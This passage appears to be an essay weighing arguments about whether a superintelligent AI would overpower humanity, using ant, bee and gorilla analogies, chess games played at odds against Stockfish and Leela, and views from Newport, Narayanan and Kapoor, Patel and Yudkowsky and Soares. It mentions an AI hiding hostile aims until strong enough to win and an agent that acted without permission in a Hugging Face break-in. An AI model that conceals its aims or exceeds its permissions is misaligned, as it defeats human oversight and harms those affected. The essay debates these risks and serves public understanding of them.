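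Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames OpenAI's recklessness. Newport says the company took a common kind of agent, gave it dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies into a poorly secured environment. That may well be right, but it also means a machine doesn't have to be smarter than its developers to do something they didn't intend.

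### How people differ from ants

AI companies design their systems, train them on records of human societies and choose when to run them, but ants did nothing comparable with people. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, accepts that the analogy is "very much broken" because AI is our own creation. Ants also have no theory of people, whereas Hanson, quoted in Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), points out that people already have sciences of mind and computation that help them understand other minds in general terms.

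These are real advantages, but none of them ensures that a machine has good aims. A model trained on human writing learns what people care about, but it may still have different aims, as a successful con artist does. A company's control over when to run a system helps only if the company recognises the danger in time.

Even an obedient machine might harm us or fail to protect us. Conitzer imagines that ants have made people loyal to them. In one story, people greatly enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies for people to spear. In another, people are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. They discover a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away from the nest, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The ants can't ask for what they need because they have no concept of infectious disease.

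This problem depends on a large gap in understanding, unlike the arguments about conflicting aims. People have understood some machine-made proofs, and if a machine could explain its options to them in the same way, they would be better off than the ants, though they would still have to trust the explanation.

Being able to talk also makes bargaining possible. A common objection to the idea that a superintelligence might trade with people is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks we don't because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return. By Grace's estimate, a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. Both sides would also benefit if ants agreed to leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey outside. AI systems can already make agreements in our language. But Grace accepts that machines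 may eventually do everything people can do, while ants can still do many things that we can't. A machine might then have little to gain from us except our agreement to stay out of its way.

People depend on bees to pollinate many crops, so beekeepers protect the bees from disease and predators. Beekeepers also move hives to wherever farmers need them, calm the bees with smoke, and replace much of their honey with cheap syrup. Being useful has helped honeybees survive but has given them no say in how they live. If machines came to depend on people for electricity or repairs, that dependence might likewise keep us alive without leaving us in control.

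The human failure to eradicate mosquitoes is poor evidence that a machine would fail to wipe out people. Mosquitoes have survived more than a century of campaigns against them, and malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, partly because mosquitoes are small and numerous and produce a new generation within weeks. Their populations therefore recover quickly and can evolve resistance to insecticides. People, by contrast, take decades to raise a generation and rely on farms, power grids and hospitals.

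A much smaller gap can also be dangerous. Gorillas share almost 98% of our genes (Campanella, 2024, *Which AI Risks Matter?*), yet their survival now depends largely on what people do. Human groups have conquered each other without a comparable gap in intelligence. When Spain conquered the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521, it had steel weapons, horses and tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. So people could be in danger even if the beetle comparison is exaggerated. But Spain's advantages didn't include superior intelligence, so the conquest isn't evidence that intelligence alone brings power.

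### Starting a queen down

Chess players can test how much skill makes up for a lack of resources by having the stronger side start with fewer pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes playing the program Stockfish as an amateur rated about 1100. Based on their ratings, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an equal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning.

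titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can beat any advantage in intelligence. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face the world's armies while still relying on people for its electricity. One reader replied that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself until it was strong enough to win, and that detecting its deceit would itself be a contest of intelligence.

Later programs have got much better at playing with a handicap. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted that program, which is also superhuman, for games in which it starts with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela played strong club players and masters without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. All the winners had accuracy scores of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

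In 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 fast games in which it gave up a queen in return for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. The handicap needed to beat a program depends on how well it has learned to play from behind, so titotal's results are better evidence about Stockfish than about the limits of intelligence.

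Extra time helps people considerably. Playing without a rook, Leela scored 75% in three-minute games against grandmasters with an average rating of 2714. In the Jerusalem games, each person had 90 minutes, and Leela scored 71% against players whose average rating was only 2166. If real conflicts work similarly, a machine that had to win over several years would need a much larger advantage than one that could win in an afternoon. This is one reason the speed of an intelligence explosion matters for safety.

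Understanding AI argues that chess is a poor model for such conflicts because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple. In war or politics, clever plans often fail because of something nobody knew. titotal thinks secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. Chess results can't show which view is right.

### Capability and power

Some sceptics accept that machines may become very capable but deny that this would give them power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) objects that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals would imply that Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority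 and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

Understanding AI similarly argues that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but didn't gain much political power, because their ideas were useful only to governments that could enrich uranium or intercept enemy messages.

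But Fermi and Turing couldn't copy themselves. One of Patel's readers pointed out that an AI whose copies share what they know is already a collective. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. People could then give machines a great deal of power through their decisions about what to buy and whom to employ, without any machine having to outwit them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much faster progress. Their "best wild guess is that it wouldn't take a week" for a superintelligence to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. *Understanding AI* replies that they contradict themselves, because they also argue that no observer, however clever, could predict the results of evolution. Living things may be too complicated to design without slow experiments. This is a strong objection to the one-week estimate, but it doesn't rule out a machine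 doing it in ten years.

The review also argues that people wouldn't have to face a hostile AI alone, because they could consult another AI that was almost as capable. That would help a great deal if the second AI were trustworthy. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that companies can't reliably choose a machine's aims, people couldn't be sure of the second AI's aims either.

### Institutions as a brake

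In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Clinical trials of new drugs are one example of such a limit. If machines gain power mainly when hospitals, banks and governments choose to give it to them, people will have many chances to notice problems and refuse.

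In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a later guide on their site, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also argue that human ability comes largely from tools, so better AI can make people more capable too, and comparing a machine with an unaided human brain exaggerates the gap.

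This is probably the best reason to doubt that superintelligence would lead directly to control. It is a weaker reason when a machine acts without permission, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. People also have good reasons to remove some of these limits. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to find ways to speed up drug testing. A slower transfer of power gives people more time to prevent a disaster, but they may not use it well.

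Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. The prediction about persuasion is narrow, since a machine could be much better than people at changing opinions without being able to talk anyone into harming themselves. If machines did become far better at persuading people to act against their own interests, they could gain the authority and trust that Patel thinks power depends on.

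### Whether anyone can build it

Newport rejects an earlier step in the argument, writing in September 2026 that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. In Newport's view, companies that expect their models to work out the missing steps are repeating an idea from the 1960s without engaging with the technical details.

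Newport is right that nobody has shown that superintelligence is possible. But not knowing how to build something is less of an obstacle in AI than in most engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies trained today's models without first understanding how intelligence works. Ten weeks after Newport's post, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This is evidence that language models can go further than sceptics expected, although computers can't check most of what people do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

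Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often combine in these debates: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost immediately. Williams notes that each claim involves both a direction and a speed. Newport disputes the direction of the first two, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly dispute the speed of the third. The anthill argument assumes that superintelligence is possible, but not that it will arrive soon or change the world within a year.

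Newport still thinks the pursuit of superintelligence is dangerous, because people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever made will care less about the damage they do. Newport expects that damage to be "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Such harm requires only a capable agent, a badly chosen goal and access to other people's computers.
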